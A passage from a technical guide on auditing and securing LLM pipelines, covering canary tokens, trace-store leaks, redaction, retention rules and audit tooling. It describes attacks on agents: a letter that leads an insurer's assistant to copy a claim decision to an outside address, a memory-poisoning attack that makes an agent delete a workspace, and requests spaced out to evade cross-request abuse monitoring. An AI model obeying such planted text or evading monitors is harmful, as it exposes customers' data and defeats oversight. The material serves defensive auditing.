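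At Novita, requests went to MiniMax, a company the customers had not chosen, without anyone stealing them. A planted AWS key would probably not have triggered an alert, since an established model developer has little reason to try a stranger's key. A planted link could have exposed the error only if MiniMax's systems opened it. The insurer's query for unapproved providers would probably have missed it as well, because the router would have reported Novita as the provider and a trace would have recorded that name.

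### What silence proves

Suppose an operator plants n canaries and nobody uses any of them. Let p be the chance that a canary leaks and that someone then uses it while the operator is watching. If the canaries are independent, the chance of seeing no use is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 silent canaries, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the comparison of routes above, provider B had 50 silent canaries on each route, which is weak evidence that B is safe because the true rate on each route could still be as high as about 6%.

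The bound applies only to leaks that lead to a use. If c is the chance that someone copies the prompt and u is the chance that a person with a copy uses the canary, then p = cu, and the upper bound on copying is

c ≤ 3/(nu)

If thieves try one in ten of the keys they copy, 300 canaries with no alerts are consistent with somebody copying 10% of prompts. If they try one in a hundred, somebody could be copying every prompt. An operator rarely knows this fraction, u. A thief who wants the insurer's letters for their medical details may never try a key, and then no number of canaries would reveal the copying.

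The assumption of independence can also fail badly. The largest theft Dragos found was limited to a few short periods, and everything sent during them was lost. Suppose a provider leaks for two separate hours in a 30-day month. If the insurer sends all 300 canaries in one hour, it will almost certainly miss both leaks. If it sends one every 2.4 hours, the chance that at least one falls in a leaking hour is about 66%. If it sends one every hour, 720 in all, a canary will fall in each leaking hour.

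The operator also has to wait for results. Cybernews reports that providers keep prompts for days, months or indefinitely, and that someone opened some of Dragos's links months after the request. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a similar delay in Permiso's experiment with a published AWS key, which attackers tried early but used heavily only about 40 days after the leak. The first attempt would have been enough to raise an alert, but an operator who closed the account after a month would not have learned what the attackers wanted it for.

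### Testing the insurer's router

The insurer should not put canaries in Ms Adler's own requests, because the model might repeat a fake password to her or try to use it through a tool. Instead, the insurer can write a test prompt like the one in S3, with an invented customer and an invented letter containing an AWS key and a link. A test account with no tools then sends this prompt through the same router with the same settings. Nobody should display the answer in a browser, because the browser might open the link.

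The prompt could also leak through the insurer's outside trace store. If the full test prompt went there, a thief at the company running the store could use the key, and the insurer would wrongly blame the router. The insurer should turn off content capture for the test or put a different canary in the stored copy. That canary would test the trace store separately.

A filter could also remove the canary key before the prompt leaves, and the insurer would take the absence of an alert as a sign that the data was safe. A gateway record of the outgoing text would show whether it still contained the key.

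The test needs some safeguards:

- The prompt must contain no live credentials and no real customer's data. Everything in it should be something the insurer would not mind a stranger reading.
- The AWS key should belong to an isolated account, with no link to the insurer's other accounts, no permission to do anything useful and an alarm on spending. The thieves in the Dragos study tried to switch on AI models and create users.
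- The insurer needs a register of canaries, kept outside the trace store and open to few people. The register can hold a hash of each canary instead of the canary itself, which would still let the insurer look up one that somebody had used.

A few lines of the register might look like this:

| Canary | Sent | Provider reported by the router | Privacy setting | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-206 | 3 March, 09:00 | A | ZDR | None |
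| K-207 | 3 March, 10:00 | A | ZDR | 3 March, 16:40 |
| K-208 | 3 March, 11:00 | A | ZDR | 4 March, 02:15 |
| K-209 | 3 March, 12:00 | A | ZDR | None |
| K-210 | 3 March, 12:05 | B | ZDR | None |

The attempts to use K-207 and K-208 show that someone could read prompts on the route to provider A at 10:00 and 11:00. No one tried K-206 or K-209, which suggests that the theft began after 09:00 and ended before 12:00, but the thief may have taken those keys without trying them.

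The insurer can then search its own traces for every request that went to provider A that morning and list the customers whose letters may have leaked. This works only if its model-call spans record the provider that the router reported. Otherwise, the insurer has to treat every customer who used the assistant that morning as possibly affected.

When the insurer reports the finding, it can give the provider the time of the request and the first few characters of the canary, as Dragos did. The provider can then look for the request in its records. If anyone later uses the complete canary, they did not get it from the insurer's report.

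Moore also advises customers to test whether a privacy setting changes where their requests go. The insurer can send half of its test prompts with the ZDR setting on and half with it off, in random order over the same weeks. If the router reports the same mix of providers for both halves, the setting probably has little effect on routing, although the providers may still treat the two halves differently.

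Canaries can also help detect data that leaves without passing through the pipeline. If an insurance clerk uploads a claims file to a public chatbot for a summary, the insurer's own assistant isn't involved, so no trace records the upload. The insurer could place a fake claims file in a staff folder, with a unique link to its own server inside. If someone uploaded the file and the chatbot opened the link, the insurer's server would log the request. The clerk's word processor or the company's virus scanner might open the link first, so the insurer would need to recognise their addresses. This method would miss uploads to chatbots that never open links and uploads that don't include the canary file.

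## Preventing the stored traces from becoming a leak

Ms Adler's policy, the repair firm's letter and the decision on her claim come from separate systems at the insurer, each with its own permissions. Her trace holds copies of all three, along with the assistant's instructions and its answer. Anyone who can open the trace can read all three, even without access to the systems they came from. If the insurer records full text, its trace store holds the same kind of material for every customer who has written to the assistant.

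The store may also contain working passwords and access keys, because tools sometimes receive them as arguments or print them in error messages. A thief who finds one can use it to get into the systems behind the pipeline.

### Leaks from trace stores and analytics companies

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz took just minutes to find a store of this kind that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left open to the internet. Anyone with a web browser could query the database without a password. One table held over a million log entries, with chat messages and API keys in plain text. One of its columns was called `span_name`, so at least some of the entries probably came from tracing. The logs dated from 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings, which Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek promptly closed the database when Wiz got in touch.

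A trace store with a login page can leak too. Miggo Security discovered that a page in LangSmith, LangChain's widely used tracing service, would send a user's requests to any server named in the link that opened the page. A malicious website could open such a link in a logged-in user's browser, which would then send the user's session token to the attacker. The attacker had five minutes to use the token to read the inputs and outputs of tools, which might include customer records, database queries and source code. Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed its hosted service that month, released a patch for customers who run LangSmith themselves, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

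The tracing code inside an application can also have faults. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026), a public vulnerability record, describes one in LangSmith's libraries. An attacker could put a server address in the `baggage` field of a request, and the library would send trace data to that address. An application with this fault could leak its traces even if the trace store was secure.

In May 2026, attackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which sells tools for tracing and testing AI applications. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the company discovered the intrusion on 4 May and wrote to its customers the next day. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the account held secrets used to connect to cloud-based AI models, and Braintrust told customers to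 replace their keys.

Suppliers that hold only metadata can also leak it. In November 2025, an attacker exported some data from Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and user identifiers among the data that may have leaked. The attacker got no prompts, answers or keys, but OpenAI warned customers that someone could use the details to write convincing phishing emails, and it stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI received the affected data 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the attack, so an operator may wait weeks to learn which users a supplier has exposed.

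Analytics scripts on a chat page can send data out without any break-in. Researchers who examined ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in 2026 found that all four websites sent conversation URLs to outside analytics, advertising or support companies. ChatGPT and Grok also sent the conversation's title, which often reveals its subject. Most private conversations can't be read with the URL alone, but Grok's default settings let anyone with the URL open the conversation. The researchers had no evidence that an outside company had done so. An operator that uses analytics on its own chat page can exclude conversation titles and identifiers from the data it sends.

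### Protecting the text from capture to deletion

An operator can protect trace text at several stages. The later it acts, the more people and companies have already had access to the text.

| Protection | Who can still read the raw text |
|---|---|
| Do not capture it | The people and companies that handle the request itself |
| Redact in the application | The same, since the tracing system receives only what redaction missed |
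| Redact in the collector | Also whoever runs the collector |
| Encrypt the store's disks | Also the store's operator and everyone who can search the store |
| Separate tenants | The tenant's own users and the store's administrators |
| Restrict and log access | Approved reviewers and administrators |
| Delete | Anyone who kept a backup or an export |

Text that the insurer never records cannot leak from its trace store. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and answers unless an operator opts in, but a tracing product may use different defaults or change them in a new version. The insurer can check what is recorded by sending the assistant an invented word and searching for it in the trace store, the application's logs and its error reports. It should make one tool call fail during this test, because an error message may repeat the tool's arguments even when content capture is off.

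If the insurer needs some of the text, the application can redact it before the span leaves the program. The policy number is often in a known variable, so the application can replace it without a detector. A letter in ordinary prose needs a detector, but patterns and name recognition found fewer than one in five leaks in the agent traces described earlier. The insurer can rely less on detectors by keeping only the attributes on an approved list. A list of forbidden attributes would let a new field through until somebody noticed it.

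If redaction happens inside each program, every team has to maintain it, and one of them will eventually forget. Redaction in the collector applies the same rules to every program. But the raw text still travels to the collector, and may wait on its disk if the trace store is unavailable. If the tracing company runs the collector, that company receives all the raw text. An operator that sends traces to two stores also has to check that redaction happens before both. Miggo Security recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring system, instead of relying on the supplier to protect it.

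Encrypting the disks protects against someone who steals a disk or an encrypted backup. It would not have helped DeepSeek, because a database decrypts its contents to answer a query, and anyone could query DeepSeek's. It would not have stopped someone with a stolen LangSmith token either. The insurer would get more protection by encrypting the text inside its application and leaving only times, tool names and document identifiers readable. The tracing company could then store and search this metadata without being able to read the letters. But nobody could search the text in the store, so any detector would have to run before encryption.

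Encrypted text can still be risky to publish. In August 2026, researchers found they could read encrypted blocks of model reasoning in published transcripts, and the providers then made fixes.

A trace store that serves several tenants has to keep their traces separate. Many stores do this by filtering each search by tenant, and a missing filter is the same fault that put another customer's report in Ms Adler's prompt. Separate databases cost more to run, but a search in one cannot return traces from another.

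Most engineers need only timings and errors, so the insurer can give them the metadata and let a few reviewers open the text for a stated reason. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a similar arrangement for prompts the company keeps. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot change records every access.

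Permission to read traces can expose more data than the operator intended. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59152* describes another flaw in LangSmith's libraries, fixed in version 0.8.18. The flaw let someone who could send a request to an affected server make it upload one of its own files as an attachment to a trace. A contractor with permission to read traces could then have opened the file without access to the server.

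Deletion has to cover copies of the traces as well as the store. Developers paste traces into support tickets and turn them into test cases, and backups may last longer than the original. If the application encrypts each customer's text with a separate key, the insurer can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy of that customer's text unreadable, including those in backups. Copies that someone exported as plain text remain readable.

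### What an investigator can do with a redacted value

Redaction protects customers but can also remove the evidence of a leak. How much an investigator can still find out depends on what replaces the original value. Suppose a span contains the nine-digit policy number 204518833, and the insurer has 300,000 policies. The codes below are invented.

| Method | Stored value | Can an investigator match it across spans? | Can anyone recover the number? |
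|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | No | No |
| Masking | `*****8833` | Only roughly, since about 30 policies share the last four digits | Only by using other clues |
| Reversible token | `POL-7Q2M` | Yes, if each number always gets the same token | Yes, with access to the table of tokens |
| Unkeyed hash | `5e0c…` | Yes | Yes, anyone can by trying every number |
| Keyed hash | `a41f…` | Yes | Only with the key, by trying numbers |

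Reversible tokens are suitable when someone will have to contact the affected customers. The application replaces each number with a random token and records the pair in a table. An investigator works with the tokens and asks for the real numbers only when the list of victims is complete. The table is itself a valuable target, so the insurer has to store it separately from the traces.

An unkeyed hash gives much less protection than it appears to. Functions such as SHA-256 are designed so that nobody can calculate the input from the output, but a nine-digit number has only 10⁹ possible values. A thief can hash each of them and look for the result in the stolen traces. At 10 million hashes a second, which is within reach of an ordinary computer, this takes

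10⁹ / 10⁷ = 100 seconds

The thief can save the results and use them to reverse every policy number in the store. Some developers add a random value, called a salt, to each number before hashing it. That makes the saved results useless, but if the salt is stored next to the hash, the thief can still recover any one number in 100 seconds. Equal numbers with different salts also have different hashes, so the investigator can no longer match them.

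A keyed hash solves both problems by adding a secret to the calculation. The usual method is HMAC, a standard way of combining a key k with a value x:

t = HMAC(k, x)

The same number and key always give the same t, so an investigator can match values across spans. A thief without the key can't test a guess, because hashing 204518833 without k gives an unrelated result. Guessing a random 256-bit key would require searching about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. But a thief who gets the key can again recover the numbers in only 100 seconds, so the insurer should keep the key in a separate system that the trace store cannot reach.

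In Ms Adler's trace, keyed hashes would leave the following:

| Span | Original value | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Ms Adler's policy number | `a41f…` |
| S2 | Policy number in the repair firm's letter (D2) | `a41f…` |
| S2 | Policy number in the assessor's report (D3) | `7c09…` |
| S2 | Email address in D2 | `e5d2…` |
| S6 | First recipient | `b830…` |
| S6 | Second recipient | `e5d2…` |

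A reviewer can see that D3 belongs to a different policy and that the second recipient's address also appears in D2. That is enough to find the first two faults in the insurer's pipeline without reading a name, a number or an address. But someone has to read the letter to find out whether it asked for copies of all correspondence.

The matches work only if every program hashes values in the same way. "204 518 833" and "204518833" give different hashes, so the application should remove spaces and punctuation before hashing. It should also store enough of the hash to avoid chance matches. With only eight hexadecimal digits, about ten pairs among the 300,000 policies would share a hash, and a reviewer might mistake one customer for another. With sixteen digits, there would almost certainly be no such pairs.

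Keyed hashes don't make the traces anonymous. The insurer can identify the owner of D3 by hashing every number in its policy register and seeing which one gives `7c09…`. A person without the key can also learn from how often a hash appears, since one that appears in 3,000 traces probably belongs to a large broker. Someone who can use the assistant and read its traces can type in a neighbour's policy number, note the hash, and search the traces for it.

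Changing the key every few months limits the damage if someone steals one. It also prevents the insurer from matching traces from before a change with those from after it, unless it keeps the old keys for its investigators.

### How long to keep traces

Investigators would like to keep every trace because they can't know in advance which will matter, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts this. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and an organisation may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Keyed hashes that the insurer can link back to customers are still personal data. Looking for leaks is a legitimate purpose, but the insurer would have to explain why it needs the full text of a letter a year after answering it.

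Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system classed as high-risk must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

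The listed uses include setting prices and assessing risk in life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about water damage probably falls outside them. Even for a high-risk system, the Act's general rule covers events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It doesn't require operators to keep the text of every prompt, so they can often follow both laws by keeping detailed event records and deleting the text early.

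A short retention period reduces what a thief can take. If traffic is steady, a store that deletes text after 30 days holds about 8% as much as one that keeps it for a year. But some faults last much longer. The routing error at the inference provider Novita lasted 167 days. A customer who kept traces for 30 days and heard about the error on its last day would have lost the records of the first 137.

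The insurer could therefore set different periods for different records:

| Record | Where the insurer keeps it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts, documents and answers | Its own encrypted storage | 30 days |
| Metadata and keyed hashes | The trace store | 12 months |
| Traces that belong to an open investigation | A separate store with few users | Until the investigation closes |

With these periods, the insurer could still list every request that went to Novita and the customers affected, but it could read only the most recent letters. The periods are examples, and an operator that usually discovers leaks after two months would need to keep text longer. This arrangement would also remove the fourth fault in the insurer's pipeline, because the outside company that runs the trace store would no longer receive the text.

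### The retention rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

A model provider may keep its own copy of each prompt, whatever the insurer does with its traces. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers can have zero data retention (ZDR) instead if OpenAI approves it.

Some functions store data even with ZDR on. If the insurer's developers used OpenAI's `/v1/conversations` endpoint to manage the chat history, OpenAI would keep the conversations until the insurer deleted them. The account's settings page would still show ZDR as on. A reviewer can find this unsafe configuration by comparing the endpoints in the model-call spans with OpenAI's list of endpoints eligible for ZDR.

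OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about ZDR for their most capable models in the summer of 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had ZDR for its other models. Its main reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, and a system that checks each request and immediately discards it may miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used credentials stolen from business customers, and that such use is difficult to detect without observing traffic over time.

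Anthropic lost some goodwill over the policy because many companies in regulated industries could not let another supplier hold their data without notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Anthropic had expected complaints. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, one of the company's own reports predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the change.

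OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would continue to offer ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agrees that some serious risks appear only across several requests, but argues that keeping sensitive content conflicts with many customers' security duties and promises. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, content in ZDR deployments stays in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't read the content even when it has been flagged. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

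Anthropic then moved towards the same design. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and, as Metz reports, planned to release an early version on 23 November. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can use their own cloud storage and encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, periodically scans the stored data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the resulting alerts contain no prompts or responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

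The two companies' rules are now more alike than the summer's announcements suggest. By default, both retain an ordinary business customer's data for roughly 30 days when it uses their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a temporary ZDR option for eligible customers, which Anthropic may withdraw. Similarly, OpenAI's documentation says the company can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after written notice. In cases of severe risk, OpenAI staff may then read content that its systems have flagged.

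Both companies argue plausibly for looking across requests, but neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks this catches that checking single requests would miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't explain why 30 days is the right period and hasn't disclosed how much traffic its systems examine together. An attacker who spaced requests far enough apart might therefore avoid detection, and customers can't judge how much spacing that would take.

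Customer-held storage also gives the operator more data to protect. Even if the insurer had turned off content capture to keep letters out of its traces, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would put them in a second store, which keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days. That store would need the same access rules and deletion checks as the traces. The insurer's own staff would also have to investigate the alerts, because nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations that triggered them.

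## Conducting a security review with traces as evidence

A review of the insurer's assistant starts with two lists. The first lists every component that handles a request, from the retriever to the trace store, and the company that runs each one. The second lists the data allowed to pass between components. For example, a customer's letters may enter the prompt when that customer asks a question, and the decision on a claim may go to the addresses in the customer's record.

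### Claims that records can settle

The reviewer then turns each permitted flow into a query. The wording matters, because no query can settle a claim such as "the assistant emails only the right people". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends fixing four things before anyone reads a record. For emails, the insurer could write:

- Policy: under version 3 of the email rules, every recipient must be in the customer's record when the email goes out.
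- Scope: the claim covers all emails that the assistant sent in March.
- Records: the reviewer will use the mail server's log, the change history of the customer records, and the traces.
- Decision rule: one email to any other address contradicts the claim. The records support it only if the log covers the whole of March and every recipient matches. Otherwise the claim is undecidable.

Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. Ms Adler's copied email alone would contradict it, even if the insurer had lost half of its other traces. To support it, the insurer needs a record of every email in March.

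The list of records should include who writes each one. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation from the user in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval, naming the recipient and the attachment, on a separate authorisation server, and the server has none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's claim. A reviewer who read only the agent's log might have accepted the chat confirmation as approval.

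### Test requests, production traces and confirmation

Before release, the insurer can run its queries on test requests with known correct results. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test system in which mock services replace the real ones and behave the same way each time. The agent cannot see the scoring rules. The system records tool calls, messages and the state of the environment before and after each run, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's report.

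The insurer could invent two customers with similar water damage, so that a retriever without a filter would probably fetch the wrong customer's report. A dummy mail server would accept every message and deliver none. It would also help test the tracing, because if it receives two messages and the trace contains only one email step, some of the instrumentation is missing.

After release, the reviewer runs the same queries on production traces and also reads a random sample of traces that matched none of them.

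Each match needs confirmation from a record that the pipeline didn't write. S6 shows only that the email tool reported success, while the mail server's log shows whether the copy left the company. If the fault is still active, the insurer should first copy the relevant traces to its store for open investigations. It should then limit the damage before it finishes investigating, for instance by switching off the tool's "copy to" field.

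The reviewer judges severity by what has leaked and what the fault could still leak. The router may have used only approved providers so far, but its settings put every customer's letters at risk. The missing customer filter is more urgent because any request may put another stranger's file in the prompt.

The next table follows the insurer's four faults from discovery to retest. The causes are invented.

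| Fault | How the reviewer found it | Cause | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's report in the prompt | A query compared each document's owner with the customer | A release removed the filter from the search request | Restore the filter and reject searches without one | Search as one invented customer for another's report, which must not appear |
| Email copied to a second address | The address was not in the customer's record, and changing it in the letter changed the copy | The email tool accepted any address from the model | Take recipients only from the customer's record | Use a letter that asks for copies, and check that the dummy mail server receives only the customer's email |
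| Router free to choose any provider | The reviewer compared the router's settings with the approved list | Nobody had changed the default | Allow only the approved providers | Make those providers unavailable, after which the request must fail |
| Full text in an outside trace store | An invented word from a test request turned up there | Content capture was on for every span | Keep the text in the insurer's own storage | Send a new word, make one tool call fail, and search the outside store for the word |

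Each test should also check that the customer still gets the right answer, because a retriever that returned nothing would pass the first retest. The insurer then keeps all four tests as regression tests and runs them whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the search index or a tool. These tests should use invented customer data instead of Ms Adler's letters.

These fixes are easier to test because they are in ordinary code. A recipient check gives the same result every time, so one run of each case is usually enough. If the insurer had instead instructed the model not to copy anyone in, it would need hundreds of runs to show that the model rarely does so.

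### Comparing independent counts

Auditors ask separately whether the recorded events happened and whether any events are missing from the record. A reviewer can look for missing events by comparing records from two different components. Suppose the insurer's gateway recorded 10,400 model calls last week and the application's traces contain 10,000. The other 400 calls, or 3.8% of the gateway's total, are unexplained. Some may be retries that the application counts together with the original call, and others may come from a script that nobody instrumented.

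The reviewer should match the gateway's records to the application's traces call by call, using a shared identifier, because totals can hide part of the difference. Suppose the gateway recorded 10,400 calls and the application traced 10,000, but only 9,850 appear in both. The totals differ by 400, but 550 calls are missing from the application's traces. Another 150 are missing from the gateway's records, perhaps because a developer bypassed the gateway.

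If the two records missed calls independently, the expected number of calls missing from both would be

550 × 150 / 9,850 ≈ 8

In practice the number could be much larger, because the same cause can keep a call out of both records. For example, an analyst's uninstrumented script that calls a provider with a personal key appears in neither. The provider's bill gives a third count and can also reveal stolen keys.

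Signed receipts allow a similar comparison for tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools issues one receipt for each call, with hashes of the input and output. If the model's output describes a call that has no receipt, either the call never happened or the tool ran outside this software. The output's account of the tool calls is incomplete if it omits a call that has a receipt.

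Even software written to record an agent's work can leave steps out. *Hearsay* (2026) checked 395 such records and found 33 that would mislead a reader, either because model output was missing or because the software's own text appeared as the model's. SWE-agent, a coding agent, produced 31 of the 33, so the overall rate of 8% reflects that program more than agent software in general.

### Detecting changes to the record

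A hash chain shows whether someone has changed a record after the pipeline wrote it. Each entry includes a hash that depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHA-256 and starts the chain with a fixed value. A checking program recalculates every hash and reports the first mismatch. If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and recalculating that hash breaks the link to record 501.

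An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also replace the hashes, as with a single stored hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies hash chains to robots, warns that an intruder could also delete the log or replace it with a new chain. It proposes signing the latest hash regularly or storing it with a separate trusted service. If the insurer did this every hour, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last hour of records undetected.

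Write-once storage prevents changes instead of revealing them. It blocks edits and deletions until a set date, so it is a poor place for customers' letters that the insurer may have to delete sooner. The insurer can keep the text in ordinary encrypted storage and put only a keyed hash of it in the permanent record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar arrangement where the operator clears the encrypted content but keeps the rows, so the chain can still be verified.

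Recording traces adds little overhead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand events.

Neither method shows that the original record was true. If the instrumentation recorded `openai` for a call that another company handled, the chain would preserve the mistake. It also would not reveal a step that the pipeline failed to record. An operator trying to hide a leak could write false records from the start and chain them correctly.

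*Hearsay* identifies the provider's stored copy as the only check when the operator may have altered the model's messages. In its tests with one provider, all 708 calls matched byte for byte. An operator with zero data retention gives up this evidence because the provider has no copy.

### Planting known faults

If a review finds no faults, the pipeline may be safe or the reviewer may have missed them. To measure how many faults a review catches, someone other than the reviewer can plant some in a test copy of the pipeline, for example by removing a filter, adding an outside recipient or putting a fake secret in the instructions.

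Suppose the reviewer finds 51 of 60 planted faults, a recall of 85%. Sixty is a small sample, so the true recall could be somewhat different. With p = 0.85, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.83 ± 0.09

or about 74% to 92%.

The formula assumes the faults are independent. If the insurer planted 12 kinds of fault five times each, and the reviewer always found or missed all five of a kind together, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the interval would be roughly 57% to 96%. Varied faults therefore give more information than repeated ones.

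The result can also help estimate how many real faults remain. If the same review finds 17 real faults, a recall of 85% suggests about 20 in total, which leaves three undiscovered. That is likely an underestimate, because people plant faults they can imagine, and reviewers probably find those more easily than faults nobody has thought of. The nine planted faults that the reviewer missed may be more useful than the percentage. If most of them involved memory, for example, the insurer knows which instrumentation to improve.

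### Why a replay can fail

Another reviewer may want to check a finding by running Ms Adler's request again. By then, the provider may have retired the model, a clerk may have corrected D3's permissions, and the claims database may show a payment that didn't exist when she wrote. The new run would start from different data, so the copied email might not appear even if the original finding was right.

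| What may change | What the insurer should save |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, random seed if there is one, and the provider that answered |
| Prompt | The full text as the pipeline sent it |
| Documents | The retrieved text and its version |
| Tools | The descriptions the model read and the results the tools returned |
| Memory | Every entry the pipeline read |
| Configuration | The settings, permissions and written policy in force |

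Much of the data needed for a replay is customers' text, so the insurer can replay a run only while it still has that text. Even with everything saved, a model may behave differently the second time. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pairs of agent runs, with tracing on for one run in each pair and off for the other. Both runs used the same prompt, model settings and software, but in 13 pairs they differed in their outcome or sequence of actions. Three of the five agent systems offered no way to guarantee the same random seed.

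The insurer can run some tests without the model. S5 in the trace records the exact request to send an email to two addresses. A developer can pass that request to the repaired email tool and check that the tool rejects the second address, even if the original model no longer exists. This tests the repair, but not whether a new model would also try to send a copy to the second address.

### AgentTriage and diagnoses that others can recompute

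AgentTriage lets another person recalculate the diagnosis from saved events without rerunning the agent. An adapter for each agent system converts that system's records into 13 types of event, including tool calls, memory writes, guardrail decisions and human approvals. An identifier links each attempted action to its result, so AgentTriage never counts an action with no recorded result as successful.

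Fixed rules then select one action, trace it back to its source and compare it with a policy that the operator wrote before the run. No language model is involved, so the same events, policy and software version always give the same diagnosis. Each statement in the diagnosis cites the events behind it. If the necessary evidence is missing, AgentTriage reports that the trace is insufficient.

Ying and colleagues ran ten attacks and two harmless tasks on five agent systems, leaving out combinations that one of the systems couldn't support. All 159 runs produced complete evidence packages. They then tested the diagnoses on 120 human-labelled cases. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it got the action, its status, the policy result, the relevant arguments and the required evidence right.

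| Measure | AgentTriage | Best alternative, a language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct diagnoses | 85.8% | 68.3% |
| Required evidence cited | 96.6% | 84.2% |

Both methods received the same events. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's statements lacked proper support, and a diagnosis took between 6 and 12 milliseconds.

These scores don't measure what was missing from the traces, because the people who labelled the cases worked from the same evidence packages. The agent attempted or completed a forbidden action in only 30 of the 120 cases, so the results provide less evidence about real incidents than the total suggests. The tests also used synthetic data and policies written for each scenario, whereas many operators have no written policy.

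AgentTriage could miss a leak because it diagnoses the latest action with a recorded result. In one of the paper's illustrations, it leaves out a successful file write because a later command failed. In Ms Adler's trace, it would probably select the email in S6 and skip the router call that sent D3 out of the company in S3. The insurer would need to change the selection rule so that AgentTriage separately diagnoses every step that sends data out.

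AgentTriage is also stricter than NeuroTaint about where data came from. It links a document to a tool argument only if the instrumentation recorded that link, and matching text is not enough. It therefore couldn't trace the second address to the repair firm's letter. This strictness is useful in a report for outsiders, but a reviewer would still need the test with a changed address to find the cause.

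### A single graph for settings and behaviour

AgentTriage starts from what happened in one run. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM that also includes the agent's permanent parts. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components.

One layer of the graph holds the models, instructions, tools, code and long-term memory. The other holds the events of a run, including outside input and the agent's goal, stated reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which decision selected a tool or which action wrote to memory. Nodes and links also record security details such as the source of a text and whether a user confirmed an action.

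To audit a run, Agent-BOM picks a suspicious node, follows the links back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the whole path against a rule. Li and colleagues wrote one rule for each of the ten risks on a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

The Agent-BOM paper tested its rules on OpenClaw, an agent system running GPT-5, using four staged attacks that together covered all ten risks. In one attack, an outsider disguised a command to delete files as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it to memory, and a later session retrieved it and deleted the workspace. Agent-BOM connected the outsider's message to the deletion. An ordinary trace of the later session would not have shown that connection.

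The evaluation shows that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how reliably it detects them. Li and colleagues report no precision or recall and describe no harmless runs that could have produced false alerts. Some rules depend on difficult judgements, such as whether the agent's goal has drifted from the user's request. The design also depends on data collection being safe from tampering. If the instrumentation misses a memory write, the path through the graph has a gap there.

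### How much research supports these methods

Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces and provenance covers 71 works (51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and three standards). None of the 25 benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the answer, its outside effects and any recovery. Most of the benchmarks provide tasks to complete, but testing the chain would require data in which people have labelled the links between steps.

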